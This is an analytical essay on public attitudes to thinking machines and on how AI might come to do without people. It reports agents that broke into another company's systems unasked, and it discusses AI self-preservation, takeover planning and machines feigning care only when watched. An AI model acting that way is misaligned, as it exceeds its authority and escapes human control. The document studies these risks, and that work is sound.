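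Geoffrey Hinton gave the strongest reply to Ng. Hinton, whose research on neural networks underlies the present systems, had left Google in the spring, and he pointed out that he had done so to speak freely about the danger. Because he had nothing to sell, his example shows that the argument would exist without the companies, though it does not show that the companies were sincere.

In October 2025, David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, revived the charge, accusing Anthropic of a strategy of "regulatory capture" based on fear-mongering. Amodei replied that harming startups would make no sense because they were among Anthropic's most important customers, and that the California law his company had supported exempted smaller developers. This is a decent answer about that law, but it cannot prove anything about the company's motives in general. The suspicion is reasonable, because a company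 that warns that its product is dangerously powerful is also advertising the product's power.

A suspicious listener can look for evidence that doesn't come from the company's publicity. Before 2026 there was little such evidence from outside the laboratory. The attack in July of that year provided stronger evidence, because it damaged Hugging Face, which had no reason to advertise OpenAI's agents, and because METR examined the messages the agents had exchanged. OpenAI supplied the access, so METR's view was not wholly independent. But even a reader who believes nothing OpenAI says about its own intentions has to account for some 700 agents breaking into another company's systems when nobody had asked them to.

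## How afraid was the public, and did reassurance change its mind?

In the early 1960s most Americans admired computers, though some of those admirers also found them unsettling. Later surveys show a similar mixture, with more worry in recent years. None tested whether the industry's reassurances made any difference.

### Robert Lee's two attitudes

In May 1963 Robert Lee, a sociologist who studied public attitudes to new technology for I.B.M., had interviewers question a cross-section of 3,000 Americans about computers. He described the results in Datamation in December 1966, and a fuller paper followed in 1970. The Datamation article doesn't name a sponsor, but I.B.M. is the most likely one.

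Few Americans had seen a computer by then. They knew about the machines from newspapers and election-night television, and called them "amazing" and "astounding". They understood fairly well that a computer was a general tool for solving problems, useful for payrolls, research, space flight and defence. But many also believed that a computer could solve any problem, that it always gave the right answer, and that it was a kind of superbrain that thought as people do. Few understood that programmers had to work out a method before the machine could do anything. Lee admitted that the computer industry's enthusiasm might have encouraged these mistakes.

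Lee found two attitudes in the answers. The more common was that the computer was a beneficial tool. The other was that it was an awesome thinking machine, and this attitude went with unease. He called the two "completely independent", which means that how useful a person thought computers were did not predict how uneasy that person felt.

Suppose, to use invented figures, that 80 per cent of people think computers useful and 40 per cent find them disturbing. If the two attitudes are independent, 32 per cent of people hold both (0.8 × 0.4). Now suppose that a publicity campaign persuades another 10 per cent of the public that computers are useful, and changes nothing else. 40 per cent still find computers disturbing, and the share who hold both views rises to 36 per cent (0.9 × 0.4).

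So a company could convince nearly everyone that its machines were useful without reducing their unease. To reduce it, the company would have to address the idea of machines thinking, as manufacturers did when they said that a computer only does what people tell it to do. Lee's survey gives some support to that choice of message, but it also found that the unease remained after a decade of such messages. This doesn't prove that the messages failed, because the unease might have been greater without them. People who come to find computers useful may also gradually stop worrying about them, which interviews carried out in a single month could not detect.

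### What made people uneasy

Lee reported that people were anxious mainly about the idea of a machine that could think, not about automation or losing jobs. They felt that such a machine made human beings inferior, which is close to the humbling that Turing described in 1951. Nothing in Lee's account suggests that people expected computers to get rid of them. The unease he measured concerned only machines matching people's abilities, which is the first step towards machines deliberately disposing of people.

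Lee compared the computer to the discoveries of Copernicus, Darwin and Freud, each of which had made people seem less special. Paul Armer had also blamed wounded pride. Lee's evidence for this explanation is better than Armer's because Lee had asked people, but it covers the general public and not critics such as Wiener.

People who knew more about computers were less uneasy. Lee found that college-educated people without technical training were less likely to feel uneasy if they came across data processing at work or knew someone who used computers than people of similar background who did not. People who worked directly with the machines hardly felt uneasy at all. Ulric Neisser had found the same among about 60 users of Project MAC's shared computer, and concluded that the anxiety was a passing phase.

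Neither result shows that contact with computers removes the fear, because people who disliked the machines may have avoided jobs that involved them. Lee doubted that the findings would hold once millions of ordinary people used computers, especially programs that adapted to the user and took part in conversation. Chatbots are programs of that kind, and public worry has grown since they became common.

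### The press and the thinking machine

Most of what people knew about computers in 1963 was second-hand, so the press is a likely source of their impressions. In "The Myth of the Awesome Thinking Machine" (1993), the computer scientist C. Dianne Martin compared early newspaper and magazine coverage with surveys such as Lee's. She argued that reporters had helped create the image of computers as awesome thinking machines by exaggerating and by comparing them with the brain. She thought this image might have slowed the acceptance of computers at work while leading people to expect easy solutions to hard social problems.

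The order of events fits her argument, since the headlines about giant brains came more than ten years before Lee's interviews. But a study of newspapers cannot show what their readers believed. To show that the headlines caused the unease, a study would have had to compare people who read such stories with similar people who did not. Reporters may also have called computers brains because readers already found the comparison natural. Thinking machines had been a subject of popular fiction since the 1920s.

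### Surveys in the 1970s and early 1980s

In 1971 the American Federation of Information Processing Societies (AFIPS) and *Time* magazine carried out a national survey. *Public Believes Computers Make Life Better But Expresses Major Concerns*, a short 1972 report in the engineering magazine *Computer*, is probably based on this survey, and its title gives the main result.

David Ahl, who edited a magazine for computer enthusiasts, collected 843 answers in the United States and Germany during 1975. His *Survey of Public Attitudes Toward Computers in Society* (1976) found people more optimistic than the 1971 AFIPS survey had. His sample was smaller and came from two countries, and the magazine may have reached people who already liked computers, so the difference could be due to who answered.

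In the Creative Computing results, 92 per cent of adults agreed that a person cannot escape the influence of computers, virtually the same as in 1971. That figure doesn't measure fear, because someone delighted with computers could also agree. More than a third thought that computers dehumanised society to some extent, about a quarter thought they took more jobs than they created, and nearly half thought that computer predictions influenced elections.

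A national Louis Harris poll, sponsored by an insurance company, gives better evidence that the same people both praised computers and had complaints about them. The Christian Science Monitor's *US weighs computers* reported in January 1980 that 60 per cent of Americans thought computers had improved the quality of life and 80 per cent thought they made it easier to obtain confidential information improperly. The two figures add up to 140 per cent, so at least 40 per cent of the public must have believed both.

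Morton Wagman, a psychologist at the University of Illinois, looked for separate attitudes in more detail. In *A factor analytic study of the psychological implications of the computer* (1983), he asked 121 undergraduates to rate 100 statements on a seven-point scale. He then used factor analysis to find groups of statements whose ratings rose and fell together.

The students' average rating was 4.04, almost exactly the neutral 4, with higher numbers meaning a more negative attitude. But ratings differed widely between uses. Students were favourable to computers in criminal justice (3.27) and mathematics (3.43), and unfavourable to them in medicine (4.57) and counselling (5.18). Asking people whether they are for or against computers in general would have missed these differences.

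One of Wagman's five groups of statements comes close to the fear that people would become expendable. Its strongest item was "The more we use computers the more we will devalue people's worth". Wagman thought this group and another reflected a concern that computers might eventually control society, but their statements are about human worth, freedom and what separates people from machines, and never mention machines taking control. He also had only slightly more students than statements, too few for the groups to be reliable.

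### One question since 1987

Pollsters have rarely repeated a question about thinking machines in the same words. One exception is a question the polling firm Cambridge Reports asked Americans in 1987, about how it would affect society if computer scientists really were able to develop computers with artificial intelligence. The Monmouth University Polling Institute asked 1,005 adults the same question by telephone in the spring of 2015.

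| Answer | 1987 | 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| More harm than good | 39% | 42% |
| More good than harm | 20% | 11% |
| Equal amounts of both | 29% | 43% |
| No answer or don't know | 12% | 4% |

The last figure for 1987 is what remains when the other three are subtracted from 100.

The table gives little evidence that fear rose between 1987 and 2015. The share expecting more harm than good rose by only three points, which chance could explain, and among people who chose one of the three answers it was 44 per cent in both years (39 ÷ 88 in 1987 and 42 ÷ 96 in 2015). Far fewer people expected more good than harm in 2015, and far more expected equal amounts of both. Monmouth's interviewers had just described AI as computers "being able to think for themselves", and if Cambridge Reports introduced the subject differently, that could account for part of the change.

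When the institute asked again in early 2023, soon after ChatGPT appeared, 41 per cent expected more harm than good, 9 per cent expected more good than harm, and 46 per cent expected equal amounts of each. These results were almost the same as in 2015.

In 2015 the pollsters also asked how worried people were that intelligent machines could eventually threaten the existence of the human race. Sixteen per cent were very worried and 28 per cent somewhat worried, 44 per cent in all. By 2023 the total was 55 per cent, a rise of a quarter, while answers to the older question about the balance of good and harm had hardly changed.

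In the 2015 release, Richard Scherl, a computer scientist at Monmouth, tried to reassure worried people by reminding them that there was "still a huge gap" between what machines could do and human-level intelligence. That was true at the time, but it gave them no reason to be calm about what would happen after the gap closed.

### Does knowing more reduce the worry?

The 2015 figures allow a partial check on Lee's finding about familiarity. Among people who relied on technology a great deal, 36 per cent were worried about the threat to the human race, against 56 per cent of those who did not rely on it at all. Worry also varied with education, from 28 per cent of college graduates to 54 per cent of people who had gone no further than high school. Since graduates relied on technology more, the two effects are hard to separate.

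People who had heard about AI were about as likely to be worried as those who had not. The share who were worried was 44 per cent among people who had heard a lot about recent developments, 42 per cent among those who had heard a little, and 47 per cent among those who had heard nothing. But 49 per cent of those who had heard a lot expected thinking machines to improve the quality of life, compared with 25 per cent of those who had heard nothing. Only about 120 people had heard a lot, so the figures for that group could be off by about nine points. Still, the pattern resembles Lee's in that better-informed people thought the machines more useful but were about as afraid as the less informed.

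People did not object to machines doing human work as such. Although 72 per cent thought that thinking machines would hurt jobs and the economy, 76 per cent approved of using them for risky jobs such as coal mining. More people opposed self-driving delivery trucks (67 per cent) than armed drones that decide which buildings to attack (54 per cent), whereas somebody worried mainly about human extinction would oppose the drones more.

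### Why other polls give other answers

*General attitudes toward AI*, part of a 2019 report by the AI policy research group GovAI, found that only 12 per cent of Americans thought the impact of high-level machine intelligence would be "extremely bad, possibly human extinction". This need not contradict Monmouth's 44 per cent, because the questions differ. Somebody who puts the chance of extinction at one in twenty doesn't expect it to happen, but may still be very worried.

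The same researchers found that 41 per cent of Americans supported developing AI and 22 per cent opposed it. Before asking, they had shown each person five uses of AI from a list that included translation and the diagnosis of disease. Reading about diagnosing disease may well make people more favourable to AI than hearing about computers thinking for themselves. Respondents also rated harm from AI over the next ten years among the less likely and less serious of 15 global risks.

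*Scary Robots*, a 2019 paper by Cave, Coughlan and Dihal, reported an online survey of 1,078 British people. Those who had heard of AI rated eight predictions from 1 (concerned) to 10 (excited). For the prediction that computers might become "more powerful than us", 45 per cent chose one of the three most concerned ratings and 7 per cent one of the three most excited. Thirty per cent thought it likely. The prediction that AI might "replace the need for humans in jobs, relationships and socialising" concerned more people, 51 per cent, and 35 per cent thought it likely. That prediction also mentioned over-reliance on machines, so it is unclear which part worried people.

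The Pew Research Center has asked Americans since 2021 whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned or more excited. The share who were more concerned rose from 37 per cent in 2021 to 50 per cent in 2025, when 10 per cent were more excited. The question is about daily life, and a person can be concerned about fake videos or homework without thinking about extinction. But Pew has asked the same question each time, and concern rose while millions of people were starting to use chatbots. The phase that Neisser called passing has not ended, at least for the public as a whole.

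None of these questions distinguishes between different fears. Someone who expects machines to rebel like Čapek's robots and someone who expects a badly programmed missile system to start a war would both tell Monmouth they were very worried.

### How to test a reassurance

A researcher in 1955 could have tested whether reassurance worked by randomly dividing a few thousand people into two groups. One group would hear that computers only follow instructions, and the other would hear a talk on another subject. A few weeks later, both would answer Lee's questions. If the first group was less uneasy, the message had worked. I.B.M. had the money to do this and, in Lee, the right sort of expert. Surveys taken years apart cannot replace an experiment like this, because the machines, the news and the people all change between them.

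A successful result would not show whether the fear was sound. Lee was right that the public of 1963 held some mistaken beliefs, since no computer of the time could solve every problem or think as people do. But someone could give up every false belief on Lee's list and still have good reason to share Wiener's worry about speed.

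## What would machines need before they could do without people?

Most of the early writers assumed that machines would somehow learn to manage alone, though Čapek's robots wear out for lack of a formula.

In 2026 AI systems depend on people for nearly everything except the computing itself:

- Energy: crews run the power stations and mend the lines after storms.
- Raw materials: miners dig the very pure quartz that becomes silicon, along with copper and other metals.
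- Chips: technicians in a small number of plants, many of them in Taiwan, etch circuits onto silicon wafers.
- Other parts: factories make the transformers, cooling pumps and cables.
- Repair: somebody replaces whatever breaks, including the machines that make the parts.
- Legal permission: people and their companies own the buildings, sign the electricity contracts and hold the permits, and a court can order a data centre to close.

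In Cotra and Lee's magazine debate *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra of METR guessed that it takes tens of millions of people to keep today's AI systems going, but said that nobody had mapped the whole chain.

### Von Neumann's machine

John von Neumann, a Hungarian-American mathematician, worked out in theory how a machine could build a copy of itself. He had the outline by 1948, according to *From Idea to Reality*, a history of self-reproducing machines. If the machine worked from a complete description of itself, that description would have to include a description of the description, and so on without end. Von Neumann avoided this problem by having the machine use the description twice.

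His machine has a constructor *A*, a copier *B*, a controller *C* and a tape that carries a description. If φ(*X*) stands for the description of a machine *X*, it works like this:

1. *A* reads φ(*X*) and builds *X* out of parts lying around it.
2. *B* copies φ(*X*) mark by mark, without interpreting it.
3. *C* starts *A*, then *B*, then puts the new tape into the new machine.

Suppose a machine that can build whatever its tape describes is given a tape describing its own machinery. It will build a second machine, and its copier will give that machine a copy of the tape, so the second machine can do the same. The tape doesn't need to contain a description of itself, which avoids an infinite regress. If the tape also describes an extra device, the offspring will have that device too, and an accidental change in that part of the tape will pass to later generations.

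Von Neumann showed that a machine can make another as complicated as itself, or more so, and that its descendants can evolve. Butler and Alfred Marshall had only supposed this. *Von Neumann and Natural Selection*, a set of university lecture notes, stresses that he wanted machines that could evolve and knew of simpler ways to make machines that only copy themselves. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* quotes the remark that a constructor able to build anything is "absurdly overkill" for a machine that only has to reproduce.

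Von Neumann's one detailed design for a self-reproducing machine was set on an imaginary grid, where the machine and its tape filled about 200,000 squares. No computer of the 1950s could run it. Umberto Pesavento and R. Nobili got a version with slightly extended rules working in 1994, as Pesavento reports in *An Implementation of von Neumann’s Self-Reproducing Machine*.

The proof leaves out most of the needs listed above. Von Neumann's machine has no fuel supply and cannot repair itself, and the parts it uses are already available. He knew that real machines fail. In lectures published in *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata*, he said there could be "no question of eliminating failures", and that a designer can only arrange for most of them not to be fatal.

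Size makes this harder. If each of *n* parts has a chance *p* of failing in a given hour, the chance that at least one fails is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

The ENIAC, the largest computer von Neumann mentioned, had 20,000 vacuum tubes. If each tube had a 1 in 100,000 chance of failing in an hour (an invented figure), at least one would fail in about 18 per cent of hours. With ten times as many tubes, at least one would fail in about 86 per cent of hours. An industrial system has billions of parts, and at present people do most of the repairs.

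### Ten years or fifty?

*Self-sufficient AI* (Cotra, 2026) defines AI systems as self-sufficient if, should every human suddenly die, they could keep making copies of themselves indefinitely using the chips, power plants, factories and robots they already had. Cotra thought AI might become self-sufficient within five years and more likely than not would within ten. Her opponent in the debate, Timothy B. Lee, who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, put the chance within twenty years at less than 10 per cent. His median estimate was fifty years, and he allowed a 10 to 20 per cent chance that it would never happen.

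Lee and Cotra disagree mostly about robot bodies. Lee thinks robot hands are far behind human ones, which have many touch sensors and can pick things up without crushing them. He also expects it to take ten to twenty years to get from a good prototype to a hundred million robots that are cheap and easy to repair. He cited Starship as a warning. Its sidewalk robots were delivering lunches at a Virginia university six years earlier and seemed to work perfectly well, but they are still not everywhere. Cotra replied that factories already make thousands of humanoid robots, and that these mainly lack good control, which is the part AI has been improving fastest.

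Lee's other argument is about knowledge that nobody has written down. He thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished and left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the plants. Cotra answered that companies will train AI systems on this knowledge because it is profitable, and that a sufficiently capable system could work out the rest by trial and error. The profit argument is convincing for chip plants, which cannot keep up with demand, but less so for the thousands of obscure suppliers further up the supply chain, and losing even one of them could matter. Cotra's answer for those suppliers is general-purpose robots, so her forecast depends on the technology Lee doubts most.

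People would lose much of their protection well before machines became fully self-sufficient. Lee agreed that an AI could in theory run a society by directing people who wore cameras and earpieces, perhaps a decade or more before robots could replace them. He thought this would take tens of millions of people and that they would refuse. Cotra worries that the number might fall to a few thousand, a group much easier to bribe or coerce. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) similarly argues that a rogue AI without robots could still influence human leaders or pay people to do things for it. Requiring legal permission would also be a weaker safeguard, since a willing person could sign contracts for the AI.

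*Reframing AGI Confrontation with Off Earth Autonomy* (2026) describes the same decline in dependence for an industry in space. Its machines would at first import precision parts such as chips from Earth and mine heavy materials on site, then make more of the parts themselves as they became able to.

Cotra points out that AIs that killed everyone before becoming self-sufficient would also destroy themselves. RAND researchers list the ability to survive without human maintainers as one of four things an AI would need to cause human extinction, according to a summary in The Sociable. A well-informed machine would therefore have good reason to wait, but that gives no protection against a machine that is wrong about what it needs, as Čapek's robots were, or one whose goal doesn't require it to survive.

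### How fast could such an industry grow?

In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) assumed that AI could already do all human mental work at a competitive price and that there would be no new inventions. He used US government tables of what each of 402 industries bought from the others in 2017. An economy that can make its own workers can put most of its output into building more factories, and he calculated that its physical output would double about every year. If it reinvested only half its output, doubling would take 20 months.

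He also expected total output to take several years to double at first, because there are few robots now and the machine tools for making them are scarce.

Much depends on how long a robot lasts. Binder's example robot costs $30,000 and replaces a worker paid $30 an hour, so it pays for itself after 1,000 hours, or six weeks of working day and night. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) more cautiously assumes a $100,000 robot that takes six months to earn enough to buy another. Lee imagines a robot whose elbow motor wears out every week. Working all 168 hours of the week at Binder's $30 an hour, it would earn $5,040 between breakdowns, so if each repair cost more than that, it would never pay for itself. Binder's tables include the replacement of worn-out equipment, but they describe the machinery of 2017, not a robot that nobody has yet built.

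Binder responds to the objection that some tasks will resist automation by arguing that if people still had to do one task in twenty, everyone else could move to that task, so output could grow twentyfold before workers ran short. This is right about growth, but however large such an economy became, it would still depend on people, since it would stop if those workers stopped working.

*Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) reviewed nine objections to forecasts of explosive growth. It found most of them unlikely to be decisive, but concluded that high confidence in such growth was unwarranted. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) models an economy in which physical work needs far more computing power to automate than mental work does. In its worked example, machines take over the mental task after about 11.5 years. Workers keep a substantial share of income from the physical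 task for a long time afterwards, but that share reaches zero by year 100. The inputs are illustrative, so the example shows only that workers could keep earning from physical work long after machines take over mental work.

### Institutions that stop needing people

People could lose their influence even if no machine ever formed a view of them. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) start from the fact that economies and governments mostly serve people fairly well, and give two reasons for it. People steer these institutions on purpose, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. The institutions also depend on people to work, pay taxes and fight, so they cannot neglect people for long. They write that the second reason is easy to overlook "because we have never seen its absence".

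The 2025 paper "Gradual Disempowerment" argues that AI is likely to remove institutions' dependence on people bit by bit. A firm that insists on human managers loses out to one that doesn't. Wages, now about 60 per cent of American output, shrink as a share of income, and households lose the spending power that lets them decide what firms produce. A government funded by taxes on AI companies has less reason to listen to voters. Companies that have grown rich by replacing people can also spend money to influence the laws that might have slowed them down.

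Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people stay comfortable but decide less and less, from absolute disempowerment, in which they cannot afford necessities because machines outbid them for land and energy. A falling share of income is not enough to cause absolute disempowerment. If output grew a thousandfold while the share going to wages fell from 60 per cent to 1 per cent, total wages would still be almost 17 times higher (1,000 ÷ 60). People would be richer, but nearly all the economy's decisions would be about something other than people.

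In the fictional scenario in *TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023), automated firms in mining, construction, transport and precision manufacturing find it quickest to deal with one another, until together they can run without buying anything from anyone else. This "production web" is von Neumann's machine spread over many companies, and it also produces the supplies he left out. It sells cheap goods to the public for years, and by the time people agree that it is harming them, they depend on it too much to shut it down. To make the story plausible, *TASRA* compares the web to colonies, which at first depended on a home country and later became strong enough to revolt. The comparison is imperfect because colonists had their own interests from the start.

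*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises accounts of this type and points out that they all assume uninterrupted progress in AI. The assumption matters because a pause at any stage would leave people with whatever jobs and votes they still had.

Pensioners are a harder case for the argument. They do little paid work, but rich democracies still spend heavily on them because they vote and because younger people expect to grow old. Deliberate control can evidently protect people whose labour nobody needs. But workers pay for most pensions, and pensioners have never made up a country's whole population. Binder worries that full automation would make every state like the oil states whose rulers can ignore their people. Norway is an exception among oil states. It was already a stable democracy when it found oil, which suggests that it matters what institutions a country has before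 the money arrives.

### Does trade always leave people a role?

Economists have a standard reply to the fear of uselessness. Even if machines are better at everything, people will be *least bad* at something, and both sides gain if they specialise and trade. This is the theory of comparative advantage. Suppose that a person and a machine can each make loaves or circuit boards:

| | Loaves per hour | Boards per hour | Boards given up for each loaf |
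|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Machine | 60 | 60 | 1 |

The machine bakes 30 times as fast as the person and makes boards 60 times as fast. But the person gives up only half a board for each loaf he bakes, while the machine gives up a whole one, so he should bake. Say he sells loaves for 0.75 boards each. An hour's baking brings him 1.5 boards, when he could have made only 1. The machine's owner gives 1.5 boards for two loaves, and the machine can make 2 boards in the time it would have spent baking them. Both end up half a board better off.

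This is correct, but it doesn't show that the person can live on what he earns. In a ten-hour day he bakes 20 loaves. He eats 8 of them and needs somewhere to live. If a machine standing on his small plot would earn 12 boards a day, the landlord can charge him 12 boards, which is 16 loaves. He then needs 24 loaves a day and has 20. Trade still leaves him better off, but he can't pay for both food and rent. The theory compares trading with not trading and doesn't address whether a person owns enough to survive on.

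His wage also has a ceiling, like that of Wiener's labourer competing with a steam shovel, and it comes down as machines get cheaper.

A further stage is possible, in which a person's work would not be worth buying at any price. A post that appears to be Cotra's describes a time, well after self-sufficiency, when people would be "worse than useless" for any physical task, such as mining ore or generating energy. In a factory that runs in the dark without air, for example, letting one person in would mean adding light, oxygen and safety barriers, and slowing the machines down. If that costs more than the person produces, no trade can benefit both sides.

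### The horses

The economist Wassily Leontief, who devised the kind of table that Binder used, expected machines to replace workers as tractors had replaced horses. American farms had about 26 million horses and mules around 1915, and about 3 million by 1960. Tractors did not have to be better at every job. A farmer was better off without a horse if a day of its work saved him 20 cents' worth of tractor time but it ate 40 cents' worth of feed. Horses kept a comparative advantage in some jobs throughout, but feeding them had taken up roughly a quarter of the country's cropland, which farmers then used for something else.

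The comparison between workers and horses fails in several ways. Horses owned no property, but people who own land or shares can live on the income after their wages collapse, as long as the courts still enforce their title. People can also vote for a pension, which horses could not. Farmers and breeders decided how many horses there would be, and bred fewer, while people decide for themselves how many children to have. The economy of 1915 was not meant to serve horses, whereas consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the American economy today.

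Most of these differences are legal rights, which protect people only while somebody enforces them. The horse comparison is therefore strongest for people who own nothing but their labour and live in a country where the owners of the machines also write the laws.

The United States now has around 7 million horses, most of them for riding, racing and company. They are there because people like them.

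### Why keep people who are not needed?

A machine that no longer needed people might still be unsure of it. Let *p* be the chance that people turn out to be necessary after all, *V* what they would be worth in that case, *c* the cost of keeping them, and *h* the harm they might do in the meantime. Keeping them is worthwhile if

*pV* > *c* + *h*

With invented figures, if *p* is 1 in 1,000 and *V* is a million, it is worth giving up as much as 1,000 to keep people. Such a chance is plausible. Cotra lists geomagnetic storms, which can wreck electrical equipment, among the dangers that a machine civilisation would have to foresee, and people survived many of them before such equipment existed. But *p* would fall as the machines learned more, and a cautious machine might keep a few thousand specialists instead of eight billion people. The term *h* also counts against keeping people. *Superintelligent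 Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* argues that an AI with a strong goal of preserving itself would have reason to end its dependence on people so that they could never switch it off.

Another hope is that machines would keep people because doing so would take few resources. J. D. Bernal, whom Taylor and Dorin quote, noted in 1929 that the Earth receives only about one two-billionth of the Sun's energy. Machines that could use the rest of the solar system would give up almost nothing by leaving the Earth alone, but they would still need a reason to do so. A rich man could give a stranger a dollar without noticing the loss, but he usually has no reason to. The argument works only if the machines place some value on people, however small.

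The argument that machines could easily spare people works badly in the early years, when the machines are still on Earth. An industry that used a thousandth of the world's energy and doubled its use every year would need all of it within ten years, and sparing people would then require the machines to give up a lot of energy.

The main question is whether people can give machines such a value. Good wanted to do this in 1959 but had no method. In August 2025 Geoffrey Hinton told an industry conference in Las Vegas that trying to keep machines submissive would fail, because they would be much cleverer than their owners. He proposed building something like a maternal instinct into them, because a mother and her baby were the only case he knew of in which a more intelligent being lets a less intelligent one control it. He admitted he did not know how to do this technically.

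The proposal at least fits the problem, because a mother looks after her baby without getting anything useful in return. But maternal care evolved over millions of years, as the family lines of mothers who lacked it died out. Developers train machines with ratings and examples, and a machine might satisfy those by acting like a caring mother only where its developers were looking.

Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who spoke at the same conference, disagreed with Hinton for another reason. She wanted AI that preserves people's dignity and their power to act for themselves. A baby with a good mother is safe but makes none of the household's decisions, and people in Hinton's arrangement would never grow up and take over as real babies do.
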